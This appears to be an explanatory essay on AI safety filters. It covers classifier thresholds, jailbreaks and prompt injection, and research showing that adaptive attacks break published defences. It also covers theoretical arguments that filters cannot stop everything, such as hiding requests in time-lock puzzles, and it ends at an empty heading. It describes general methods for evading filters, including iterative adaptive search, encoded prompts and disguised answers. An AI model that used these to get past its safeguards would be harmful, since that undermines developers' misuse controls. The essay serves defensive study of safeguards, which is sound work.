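# Can a Safety Filter That Adaptive Attackers Break Still Be Useful?

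## What is a safety filter, and what counts as breaking one?

A safety filter is a separate classifier or rule that screens an AI model's inputs or outputs and blocks whatever looks harmful. Companies that sell access to large language models run such filters because the models can give dangerous help with things like malicious software, toxic chemicals and pathogens. Security staff and vaccine researchers need much of the same help, so developers leave most of the knowledge in the model and try to control who can get at it.

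A safety filter is one safeguard among several. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute's Safeguards Team, uses "safeguard" to mean a technical measure that stops users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. More broadly, the word covers any measure against misuse, including account bans and limits on access. Developers typically combine several safeguards, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

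### One request, start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to purify a restricted chemical.

The input filter scores the question before the assistant starts to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic in which this filter is a language model fine-tuned only to tell harmful text from harmless text. Its training examples come from a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what to allow and what to forbid. For example, the list allows explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones. A second model writes sample questions and answers from the list. The developers then add translations, paraphrases and versions that imitate known attacks, and train the filter on the full set.

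If the question passes, it reaches the assistant, which has itself been trained to refuse requests of this kind. This refusal training is a safeguard but not a filter, because the network that refuses is also the one that could answer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that such training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability intact. Rewording a refused request may therefore get it answered.

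If the assistant starts to answer, an output filter scores the answer as it appears. At each token (a word or a piece of one), the filter that Sharma and colleagues trained estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a set value. The software around the filter matters too. In their tests, a bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged the answer, so one participant at first seemed to have beaten the system outright.

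Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question. For that reason, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the input filter with an "exchange classifier", which scores the question first and then the answer in light of the question. To save compute, they screened all traffic with a classifier that needs little compute and sent only the exchanges it flagged to one that needs more. The first classifier does not block the exchanges it flags, which in one version were about a tenth of all traffic.

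Systems differ in what they show the user after a block. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passes blocked biology questions to a weaker model, Opus 5, which answers them (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

The last stage is a later review of the logs. A filter that judges one exchange at a time will miss a user who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts. Reviewing the logs can reveal these patterns, and it also shows developers what their filters miss. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. In the worst cases, a human reads the record and reports the user to the authorities.

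Human review is slow, and customers object to having strangers read their data. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system meant to address these problems. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*, for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, its automated checks could only evaluate each interaction separately. The new system looks for patterns across interactions and sends OpenAI's staff a narrow signal about the type of activity, without the text.

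### From a score to a decision

This kind of classifier outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, and the company picks the threshold above which the system blocks. In an example with invented numbers, an assistant receives 100,000 requests in a day, of which 100 are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 400 |
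| 0.2 | 2 | 3,000 |

A false positive is a harmless request that the filter blocks. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 20 more harmful requests but adds 350 false positives, or about 18 for each extra harmful request stopped. Lowering it further to 0.2 stops only eight more harmful requests and adds 325 false positives for each. Harmful requests are also rare, so about 97 of every 100 requests blocked at the lowest threshold are harmless, even though the filter catches nearly all the harmful ones.

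The false-positive column is realistic. Sharma and colleagues measured a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on real traffic, close to the middle row, and Cunningham and colleagues got their later system down to 0.05%, which is the top row. No similar measurements support the column of missed attacks. When Cunningham and colleagues compared filters, they first set the thresholds so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then counted successful attacks. Some step like this is necessary because a filter could otherwise stop every attack by blocking everything. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for safeguards, deals with the problem by pairing every attack prompt with a harmless counterpart and reporting a separate score for each kind.

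Developers sometimes go far towards the bottom row, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. In cybersecurity, it set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and describes it as much larger than that of any earlier launch. In biology, the classifiers blocked almost every question at first. In the company's own testing, an August 2026 update cut the number of biology questions diverted to the weaker model by about 85%.

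Moving the threshold alone would not explain that change, since Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, added detailed exemptions for benign uses and retrained the classifier. Moving a threshold means choosing another row of the table, while successful retraining produces a better table. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether the new classifier is better overall, because Anthropic reports that it still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content but gives no figure for missed attacks to compare with the 85%.

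### What counts as a break

The table is based on the large simplification that harmful requests don't change. A real attacker whose request is caught by the filter can reword it, try again, and use any wording that scores below the threshold.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should have withheld. Jailbreaks vary widely in how much help they unlock. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes (prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign) and considers a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only the low-risk end of that range. What counts as a jailbreak is also open to dispute, since developers have an interest in a strict definition and people who claim to have broken a model have an interest in a loose one. When a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak,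 according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues reason that one successful answer would not help a non-expert much with a complicated scientific process, because that person needs detailed help with many separate steps and cannot check whether any of it is right.

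Testers use different thresholds for calling an attack "universal". FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI security, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues mainly claim that no attack got their final system to answer all eight test questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. An attack that got answers to seven of the eight would be universal under FAR.AI's rule, judging by the count alone, but it would not contradict Cunningham and colleagues' claim. They would still label it a "high-risk vulnerability" if the answers were at least half as detailed as an undefended model's, because their threshold for that label is more than five questions.

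Prompt injection is a different problem because the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the instructions make the system act against its user's wishes. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using their own tools and access. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests models by attacking them, made prompt injection one of the first benchmarks in its public Frontier Hazard Tracker.

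Attacks of either sort can be static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence it will meet. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted using knowledge of the defence or in response to how it behaves. Researchers can run thousands of static attacks overnight and repeat them on the next version of the filter. Adaptive testing is slower and usually means hiring a red team, people with an incentive to find a way past the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of such testing. Adaptive testing is closer to what a deployed filter faces because, as Cunningham and colleagues concede, adversaries typically find new attacks against defences that used to work.

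The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attack attempts that work or the share of harmful requests for which some attack works. *Explained*, Kumari's newspaper primer on jailbreaks, cites a test in which Anthropic's classifiers cut the per-attempt rate from 86% to 4.4% over 10,000 jailbreak prompts. If every attempt independently had a 4.4% chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time in 15 attempts and about nine times in ten in 50 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since repeating a failed technique doesn't make it work, so this calculation only illustrates how much the two rates can differ.

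Gray Swan's tracker counts differently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time "within 15 attacks", and against the worst model, an open one from Nvidia, 94.3% of the time. The 2.3% and the 4.4% would not be comparable even if the two tests had used the same kind of attack.

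A patch is a change a developer makes to a deployed safeguard in response to a known attack. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags ordinary coding work more often. The 99% figure is for a static attack, the technique as Amazon described it. It doesn't measure how well the classifier would block new attacks by someone who had studied it.

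### Who is attacking

We need to define the attacker before we can usefully say whether a safety filter can be broken. A threat model does this by stating the attacker's goal, what they know about the defence, what access they have, and how much time and money they can spend.

In Clymer and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who uses the assistant through the developer's own service and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The red team must be at least as capable and well equipped as this attacker, or the test will overstate the filter's effectiveness. A threat model based on a state weapons programme, one of Anthropic's concerns in biology, would require a different red team and could lead to the opposite conclusion about the same filter.

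Someone who has their own copy of a model doesn't need to break its filter. The filter runs on the developer's servers, next to the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can run it without the filter.

The attacker's budget also matters. The search in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* found a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 at a cost of about $58. It found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost of finding one for either model above $14,200. That is a strong result against an attacker with a few hundred dollars, but the novice with nearly $30,000 could in principle spend more than the test did.

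### Two different questions

A question about whether a filter "works" may be about worst-case robustness, meaning whether any attack gets through, or about risk reduction, meaning how much less harm occurs with the filter than without it. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, which would rule out perfect worst-case robustness. In the same post, it argues that its classifiers make jailbreaks difficult to produce, which is a claim about risk reduction.

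A door lock can fail any test of worst-case robustness and still prevent most break-ins. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 would-be burglars try the doors on a street over a year. Forty-five of them only turn the handle, and the other five can pick the lock in a minute. All 50 would get in if the doors had no locks, so the locks prevent nine break-ins out of ten.

The lock may still not be worth having. If each handle-turner steals $200 and each lock-picker steals $20,000, the street loses $109,000 in the year without locks and $100,000 with them, a saving of about 8%. If one of the five lock-pickers cuts a master key and hands out copies, all 50 thieves may get back in. Publishing a universal jailbreak has roughly the same effect. The lock is equally easy to pick in every case, so we can't work out how much it saves the street just from knowing that it can be picked.

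Clymer and colleagues quantify the comparison using three levels of risk. The risk is R₀ if the assistant does not exist, R₁ if the developer releases it without safeguards, and R₂ if the developer releases it with them. The safeguards reduce risk by R₁ − R₂. The release still adds R₂ − R₀, which their hypothetical developer promises to keep below a fixed ceiling. The gap between R₁ and R₀ comes from uplift, which is what an attacker can do with the model's help beyond what other available tools allow. When uplift is close to zero, even a perfect filter can reduce risk very little.

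A single working jailbreak shows that a filter is not robust in the worst case. Measuring how much the filter reduces risk requires estimates of how many people would attempt misuse, how long they would keep trying, and how far they would get without the model. Red-teaming measures none of these, so Clymer and colleagues survey experts for some of this information.

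## What happened when published defences met attackers who knew how they worked?

In academic research on worst-case robustness, one group typically publishes a defence and a test in which it stops nearly every attack. A second group then reads the paper, designs an attack for that defence, and gets through. This happened repeatedly with image-recognition programs between 2017 and 2020, and it has happened again with language models.

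### Image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers who have a copy of the classifier can find such an alteration by computing a gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the classifier's error fastest. They change the image slightly in that way, compute the gradient again, and repeat, sometimes thousands of times.

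By 2017, attempts to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly had mostly failed, and several groups were trying to detect and reject the images instead. Their detectors did much the same job as a safety filter. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of them against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know there was a detector. The second knew everything about it, including its internal parameters. The third knew the training method but had no access to the trained detector.

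Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported even against the first attacker, who used a stronger general-purpose attack than the designers had. Against the second attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98.5% of the first attacker's altered images of handwritten digits, but the second attacker beat it every time with alterations only about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier. Keeping the parameters secret didn't help much, because the third attacker could train a similar detector, practise on it, and succeed 98% of the time.

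A failed attack can also mislead the tester. When Carlini and Wagner first tailored an attack to another of the ten, the detector caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to how they had set up their own calculation, and changed the attack. A less persistent tester might have reported that the detector worked fairly well.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand fully informed attackers. Seven of them owed their apparent success to obfuscated gradients, meaning that they disrupted the calculation attackers use to find adversarial examples but left the classifier's weaknesses in place. Some added a processing step that had no usable gradient. Others altered the image at random, so the gradient changed each time, or passed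 it through so many steps that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. Standard attack software then failed, and its low success rate looked like robustness. One sign of an obfuscated gradient is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient method finds none.

Athalye and colleagues replaced the awkward steps with smooth approximations and averaged over the randomness, and the attacks worked again. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven when each was used on its own.

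Adversarial training held up better. In this method, the classifier trains on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. Formally, the trainer looks for network parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y, θ) ]

where x is a training image, y is its correct label, δ is an alteration within an agreed limit, L is the error, and E is the average over the training images. The inner part finds the worst alteration of each image, and the outer part adjusts the network to reduce the error on those altered images. The trainer recomputes the alterations as the network changes, so the network always trains against attacks on its current version.

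Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for adversarial training. On a standard collection of small colour pictures, the trained network still labelled 47% of images correctly when an attacker could shift each pixel by about 3% of its range, far below the 95% that an ordinary network scores on unaltered pictures. The training was also hard to scale up to larger images and gave only limited protection against kinds of alteration it had not included. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in tests, but hard to scale to large models and harmful to ordinary accuracy.

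By 2020, nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive test, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the newer defences they tested, usually reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. The defenders had often tested their own defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried, but no single attack worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated and that someone has to think about each defence separately.

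### Language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that testing standards fell when researchers turned to language models. Many papers test a defence only on a fixed collection of published jailbreaks or prompt injections. All of these attacks predate the defence, and its designers have often trained or tuned it on similar ones.

A fixed test works well for most software that learns from examples. A program that can read the postcodes on last month's envelopes can probably read next month's too, because nobody changes their handwriting to defeat it. But attackers change their inputs to get past a defence, so a low success rate for old attacks measures only how well the defence recognises those attacks.

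An early test, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), covered eight defences against prompt injection: three detectors, four ways of rearranging or rewording what the model reads, and one method of retraining the model. The researchers ran 100 test cases on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and gave the attacker full access to the internals of both the agent and the defence. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. Plain injections had worked in only 9% of cases on the Llama agent with no defence, so adaptive attacks did far better against the defended agent than plain ones did against the undefended one. One detector, made by the company Protect AI, flagged 61% of the plain injections but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on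 the other.

Few real attackers have that much access. Nasr and colleagues, 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, used a wider range of attacks, some of which didn't need access to the model's internals. In every attack, the attacker tries an input, sees how the system responds, keeps the most promising attempts and varies them. In the gradient version, the attacker calculates the variations from the model's internals, much as with images, but this is unreliable for text. In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model writes the attacks and learns from a score for each attempt. In the search version, a language model rewrites the best attempts so far without any retraining. In the last version, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

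The twelve defences they attacked fall into four types. The rates below are for the automated attacks.

| Type of defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra or repeated instructions keep the model on its task | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
| Training | The model learns from examples of known attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
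| Filtering | A separate classifier screens the text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 90% or more; PIGuard, 71% |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check reveals whether the text has hijacked the model | Data Sentinel, every case; MELON, 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper, for instance, reported 2% on the static attacks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% once the attacker had its full design.

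The three defences in the training row train the model on attacks prepared in advance, unlike the adversarial training that partly worked for images. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on a fixed set of attacks had already failed for images, and that meaningful robustness came only from generating new attacks inside the training loop. The filters failed because many of the successful injections read like ordinary office instructions, so a filter could not block them without also blocking a lot of harmless text.

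As a group, people did better than the automated search. Both attempted the same 29 combinations of model, task and defence. Participants together beat all 29, while the search beat 69% within 800 queries. The comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of people could try each combination and the search got one run. Only three participants attempted all 29, and the best beat 75% while the other two did worse than the search.

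If an attacker tries hundreds of times, some of the success might come from luck and not from adapting. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separated the two. They had three language models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack one another across 21 scenarios, for 945 contests in all. The attacking model saw how the defending model had responded to each attempt, while the defending model started afresh each time. On the first attempt, the share of contests that the attacker won was between 0% and 1%, depending on the defending model. Within 15 attempts it was between 7.9% and 16.8%, and still rising. (Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, in the abstract listed for the ICML 2026 conference.)

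They then reran three of the scenarios with an attacker that could not see its earlier attempts. It won none of 36 contests, while an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 with the same number of attempts. The sample is small, but the gap is unlikely to be luck. Successful attacks were also fairly specific to the model they targeted. When Jain and colleagues replayed them unchanged, the attacks worked again on the same model 67% of the time but on the other two models only 12% of the time. A model can therefore do well on a test that uses attacks developed against another model and still have serious weaknesses.

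In these contests, models attacked other models, with no separate filter. The closest thing to a defence was an added paragraph that told the model to trust its main task over later text that contradicted it. The paragraph cut attack success from 41% to 26% across six scenarios. Success fell to zero in two scenarios that relied on faked authority, but didn't change in one where the attacker was after a password.

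The most recent study in this line, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026), audited six defences that screen or rewrite a model's input. It used six open-weight models and 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. The prompts were not adaptive. They were fluent requests built on role-play and invented scenarios, whereas the defences' designers had mostly tested against machine-generated attacks containing near-gibberish. The jailbreaks worked in an average of 13.3% of conversations with no defence, and in an average of between 10.7% and 16.0% with each of the five defences for single messages.

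One of the five measures perplexity, which is roughly how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. It works on gibberish, but it flagged none of 3,000 records of these fluent prompts. So an attack can get past a defence just by differing from the attacks the designers had in mind, even if it is neither new nor adapted to that defence.

The audit's finer comparisons are less reliable. Pratap and colleagues report that SmoothLLM, a defence that scrambles some characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses, raised attack success on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. But on the same model, attack success fell from 24% to 11% under the perplexity filter, which flagged nothing and so could not have blocked anything. That drop presumably reflects variation between runs, which might also partly explain the rise under SmoothLLM. The choice of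 model clearly mattered more than the choice of defence. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence.

### What a break leaves open

These studies mostly test whether an attack exists. Nasr and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how hard each defence is to break. They assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of commodity processors could overcome it in a day. This is the normal standard in computer security, and it is suitable for testing whether a defence is robust in the worst case, but not whether it reduces risk.

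Their choice of defences also limits what we can conclude about filters against dangerous knowledge. They tested all four filters on prompt injection, and none on users asking for help with weapons. Three of the four were small classifiers, far simpler than the systems Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic. The automated search also had access to the filters' confidence scores. Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, dealt with jailbreaks. Against those two, the automated attack was run separately on each harmful request, so a success rate near 100% doesn't mean it found a universal jailbreak.

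Nasr and colleagues also left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because attacks on them could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. Such agents suit only some tasks, but they are an exception to the record of broken defences.

None of the tests let the defender ban anyone. Suspending an account would interrupt the loop that every adaptive attack depends on, at least until the attacker opened another account. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model remember earlier attempts, attack success fell from 57% to 31% in three scenarios. This is only indirect evidence about bans, and an attacker who can open a new session escapes the memory, but it suggests that tests with no memory and no bans overstate what an attacker could do to a service that has both.

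The human competition recorded the share of submissions that worked as well as whether anyone ever got through. That share might be a more realistic measure of a defence, but it may also depend on who attempted each version of a task. In one task, the share for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was in place. PromptGuard only blocks text, so it is hard to see how it could have made attacks easier. More likely, people with different skills attempted the two versions. In another task, the share for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4% with MELON in place. This suggests that MELON stopped most attacks even though it counts as broken, but the figure could be misleading for the same reason.

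The automated results are easier to compare, because the same search attacked every defence. The figures below are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "old template" is a static injection that comes with AgentDojo, and the last column leaves out cases where the search never succeeded.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Old template succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success |
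|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

Even against PIGuard, the most resistant filter, the search typically succeeded after only 46 queries, which software can send in minutes if nobody is tracking the number sent.

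The researchers who broke these defences think some of them may still be useful. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated may improve robustness in another form, if a strong adaptive test supports the claim. Zhan and colleagues note that they attacked each defence alone and that combinations might do better. Nasr and colleagues go furthest, calling detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader strategy because they can block unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

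Their own figures support that for some detectors but not for others. PIGuard and MELON stopped the old template completely. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely affected it, so on this test they were of little use even against an attacker who doesn't adapt. With PIGuard in place, however, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% without it.

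## Can a filter be patched until nothing gets through?

Most of these attacks targeted a fixed version of a defence. A company that runs a filter can patch it after each successful attack, and might hope to fix every hole eventually. Several researchers have argued mathematically that this can't happen. Their assumptions differ a lot, and some of their arguments prove less than they conclude.

### Rules that cannot cover every case

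Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the broadest claim. He argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) that for every finite set of guardrails, some prompt defeats it. He counts filters, refusal training and monitoring as guardrails.

The proof in Vassilev's (2025) preprint of the same paper adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. The statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many of these prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or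 fewer.

Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs, stop at the first verified case, and print that prompt. The program needs about log₂ n bits to record n, plus a fixed amount for everything else, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. But no program that short can print the prompt. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

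Vassilev concludes that every policy will miss some adversarial prompt, but this last step doesn't follow. The unverifiable statement is about how far a forbidden prompt can be compressed, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that. A filter that rejects every prompt is a counterexample, since the theorem applies to it but nothing gets through. A valid proof would have to use the fact that a filter must let ordinary requests pass, and Vassilev's doesn't.

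Vassilev's informal argument is more persuasive. A filter has finitely many rules, but people can express the same intent in an effectively unlimited number of ways, many of them ambiguous. Real models limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but there are far too many for anyone to test them all.

An older argument starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs or none do. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that being malware is a property of this kind, so a filter that screens the code a model writes can't always be right. They admit that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is still hard.

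Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out what results of this kind leave possible. He imagines a gatekeeper who must refuse any program that would ever perform a forbidden action. One program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true. The gatekeeper can catch a violation by watching the program run, but can't prove by watching that one will never happen. A time limit on the program makes the question answerable, although in the worst case checking the program takes about as long as running it.

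However, a gatekeeper who can't tell whether a program is safe can refuse to run it, which lets no violation through but blocks some safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that any rulebook of n bits that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program of about n bits. Adding rules therefore never eliminates all false positives. In his simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were mostly ones that somebody had to build on purpose.

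Undecidability rules out a filter that makes no mistakes, but not one whose only mistake is blocking harmless text. A chat assistant could hardly use such a filter, because almost nothing people write comes with a proof that it is harmless.

Glukhov and colleagues also give an argument that applies to texts of limited length. Suppose a user can tell the model to disguise its answer with any reversible scheme, and can then undo the disguise. A disguised harmful answer is then as harmful as a plain one. If the filter is given only the answer and not the scheme, any text could be a harmful answer in disguise, so a consistent filter must allow everything or block everything.

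This assumes that the model can carry out any such scheme perfectly and that the filter has no access to the question, which would normally contain the instructions for the disguise. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the strict result does not cover systems that evaluate the question and answer together, such as Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

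A company can patch a filter without retraining the model behind it, and a small filter adds little to the cost of each answer. But as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains, using a filter smaller than the model creates a weakness, because the model can work out things that the filter can't.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, turn this into a theorem. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model, can't see the model's internals, and must let innocent prompts through with high probability. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that the sender can lock quickly but that nobody else can open without a set amount of computation. In the standard example, opening the puzzle means computing

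r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes and r is a random number. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r, keep the remainder after dividing by n, and repeat this t times. Extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The sender chose the primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

The attacker in the proof hides a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter does not. The filter can't distinguish the unsolved puzzle from random digits. Ball and colleagues show how to use the puzzle's digits as the random choices that produce an innocent-looking prompt. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, but the model recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the hidden request.

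This proves that some models can't be protected by a weaker filter outside them. It doesn't prove that no model can be, although the headline in Quanta Magazine suggests it does. The model in the proof obeys hidden puzzles because Ball and colleagues built it that way. They reply that a regulator with no access to a model's internals would need a filter that works for any model, so one bad case is enough to rule one out. An earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), adds that flaws which look contrived have often led to real attacks. Its example is the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, through a weakness that people had considered theoretical.

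They also ran a small experiment on Llama Guard, an open filter from Meta. About 34% of 1,097 published jailbreak prompts got past it as written, and 66% to 88% did when the researchers encoded them in simple ways. Unlike the prompts in the theorem, the encoded prompts looked odd, so a developer could respond by blocking text that the filter can't read.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

If an outside filter is too weak, a developer might try to train the harmful behaviour out of the model itself. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a prompt can bring back any behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

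P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the bad part before the user types anything. Each sentence that is more typical of P₋ than of P₊ raises the weight of P₋ in what the model writes next. If the two parts stay different enough for each sentence to multiply the odds by about e^β, then some prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

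sentences makes the model behave almost as badly as P₋ alone, where ε sets how close "almost" is.

Because the prompt an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, making the behaviour much rarer gives the developer little protection. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments on Meta's Llama models that β lies between 5 and 20. Making the behaviour a million times rarer adds about 14 to log 1/α, which lengthens the prompt by less than three sentences if β is 5 and less than one if β is 20. When they tested such prompts on a version of Llama 2, a few sentences were enough to change its behaviour, and adding a protective instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

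The experiment tested attitudes, such as being disagreeable or hostile to immigration, so it doesn't show that a few sentences would extract accurate weapons instructions. The theorem covers only the model's own behaviour, and a separate filter might catch the long run of bad text that such a prompt contains.

### An attack exists, but what does it cost to find?

Even a flawless proof that some attack exists wouldn't make filters useless, because it doesn't establish how long a real attacker would take to find one. Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding an attack. He thinks patching helps because a prompt that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. In NIST's announcement of the paper, he says the goal is for "the cost of finding new exploits" to exceed what attackers can spend. He recommends that red teams keep searching for new attacks, that developers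 patch what they find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds.

Cryptography also relies on making attacks require too much computation. An attacker could in principle break a message encrypted with a 128-bit key by trying every key, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. At a trillion guesses a second, trying them all would take around ten billion billion years, so the encryption is useful even though an attack on it exists.

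But the comparison with cryptography makes filters look stronger than they are. Each bit added to a key doubles the work of guessing it. Designers of many encryption systems can also show that breaking them would require solving a precise problem, often one related to factoring large numbers, that mathematicians have failed for decades to solve quickly. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but the assumption has survived many attempts to refute it.

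There is no comparable argument that a learned filter is secure. Nobody has identified a hard problem that an attacker must solve to find wording that scores below the threshold, and no formula tells us how much work a patch adds. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, a few dozen queries were usually enough to get past even PIGuard. Ball and colleagues' construction does use a hard problem, but it uses it to protect the attacker's message from the filter.

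Adding twenty bits to a key makes it about a million times harder to guess, but by Wolf and colleagues' result, making a bad behaviour a million times rarer adds at most a few sentences to the prompt needed to elicit it. This doesn't prove that attacks are easy, because a short prompt can still be hard to find. The effort needed to break a filter has to be measured, and a new patch can change it.

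### What a patch cannot reach

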